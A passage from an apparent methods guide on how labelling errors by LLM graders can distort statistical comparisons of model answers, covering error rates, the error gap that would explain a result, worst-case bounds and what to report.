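Baumann and colleagues have human labels, so they can estimate how often a single set-up, chosen without aiming for a particular result, leads to the wrong conclusion. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaging the two error rates, 26% and 36%, gives about 31%, the figure for the best models. The smallest models reached 50%.

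The 31% probably overstates how often labelling errors seriously distort a result, because Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong even when the human labels give p = 0.06 and the model's labels give p = 0.04. In more than half of GPT-4o's false positives, its estimate did not differ significantly from the human one. Still, a false positive rate of 26% is far above the nominal 5%, because the groups contained different kinds of text and the error rates could differ between them.

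One correction of the kind described in the previous section reduced false positives to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Mixing human and uncorrected automatic labels left the rate at 30 to 38%. But the corrected tests missed true effects more often than tests on the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions overall, about 20%.

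All these figures come from social-science annotation, mostly of human-written texts such as tweets, manifestos and school essays. The risk for some models ranged from about 5% for recognising jokes to more than 65% for classifying political ideology. Deciding whether an answer recommends touch-typing is closer to the easy end of that range, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so a current grader would probably do better. The 31% figure is therefore a reason to check a consistency test, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate of the test's error rate.

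### The error gap that would explain the result

A researcher with only one labeller can turn the problem around and ask how unequal its error rates would have to be to produce the whole observed difference. If the true shares are equal and the false alarm rate is the same for both phrasings, the answer is

required difference in sensitivity = observed difference / true share of "yes"

In the running example, this is 0.07/0.70, or 0.10, which is exactly the fall in sensitivity from A to B. A difference in specificity could have the same effect, and would have to equal the observed difference divided by the true share of "not yes". The true share is unknown, so the researcher should try several values:

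| True share of "yes" | Sensitivity difference needed | Specificity difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14 points | 14 points |
| 0.70 | 10 points | 23 points |
| 0.90 | 8 points | 70 points |

Smaller differences in both rates could also combine to explain the result.

The researcher can then use the answers themselves to judge whether such a difference is plausible. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the labeller recognises about 95% of short yeses and 70% of long ones. Length could then explain a ten-point fall in sensitivity only if long answers were 40 percentage points more common among the yeses to B than among the yeses to A, which the researcher can check approximately by counting words. If the two sets of answers have almost the same lengths and styles, a large difference in sensitivity is implausible.

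The fall in sensitivity needed to make the gap non-significant is much smaller than the fall needed to explain all of it. With 400 answers to each phrasing, a difference of 6.7 points is just significant, so a fall of less than half a point would be enough to push the observed seven-point gap below that threshold.

The required error gap of seven per cent is 28 of 400 answers, so the labeller would have to miss 28 more yeses under B than under A. It labelled 142 answers to A and 170 to B "not yes". One person could read all 312 in under an hour, and would find about 28 missed yeses for A and 56 for B, the difference needed.

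### Worst-case bounds

The explaining gap assumes that the true difference is zero. Worst-case bounds don't make that assumption. They give the range of true differences that are possible given the labels and a limit on the number of errors.

Each mislabelled answer can move the share of "yes" labels by at most one answer. If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the true share therefore lies within *e* of the observed share. For a comparison of two phrasings, the errors can push in opposite directions, so the limits add up:

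true difference = observed difference ± (*e* for A + *e* for B)

In the running example, *e* is 0.085 for A and 0.155 for B, which sum to 0.24. The observed difference, A minus B, is 0.07, so the true difference must lie between 0.07 − 0.24 = −0.17 and 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31. It is −0.17 if every error under A is a false yes and every error under B is a missed yes, and 0.31 if every error is of the opposite kind.

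These bounds are too wide to show even which phrasing gets more yeses. They become useful when the labeller is very accurate or the difference is large. If only 2% of the labels were wrong under each phrasing, the true difference would lie between 0.03 and 0.11. That range accounts only for labelling errors. Adding the usual margin for sampling error, about 0.07 with 400 answers to each phrasing, would widen the range to include zero.

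Economists call this approach partial identification, because the data narrow the answer without determining it. Horowitz and Manski (1995) derived bounds for data in which up to a known fraction of the records may be wrong. Molinari (2008) showed how knowledge about the confusion matrix can narrow such bounds for misclassified data. Suppose the researcher is confident that specificity is 0.95 for both phrasings and that each sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.90. The true share of yeses is then between 0.70 and 0.79 for A and between 0.62 and 0.70 for B, so the difference is between 0 and 0.18. This rules out a higher share under B, but only if the assumed limits are right.

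Calculating the bounds doesn't require a second labeller, but it does require limits on the error rates. Without human labels to estimate those limits, it is more honest to report the break-even point. In this example, the sign of the difference is certain only if the two mislabelling rates add up to less than 7%.

### What to report

A reader should be able to replace the labeller and redo the whole analysis. That requires:

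- the raw text of every answer, including refusals, truncated answers and failed requests, with the exact prompt that produced it
- the version of the tested model, its settings, and the date of each run
- the code for every parser, and the model version, full prompt and raw output for every grader
- the written definition of each meaning category
- the list of extraction rules, with the date on which the researcher fixed it and any later additions marked as such
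- the effect, confidence interval, p-value and number of answers for every rule, with unparsed answers counted separately for each phrasing
- the result of rerunning each grader unchanged
- the human labels, how the researcher chose the answers for labelling, and the error rates for each phrasing
- the error gap that would explain the main result

Baumann and colleagues recommend much of this, including registering the models and prompts in advance and releasing both human and automatic labels. For judges, Yorke suggests choosing a few plausible alternatives beforehand and publishing how much each one changes the overall score and the individual verdicts.

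The raw answers are the most important item on the list, because a company can update or withdraw a hosted model, and then nobody can collect the same answers again. Anyone with the stored text can still read it or label it with a better grader.
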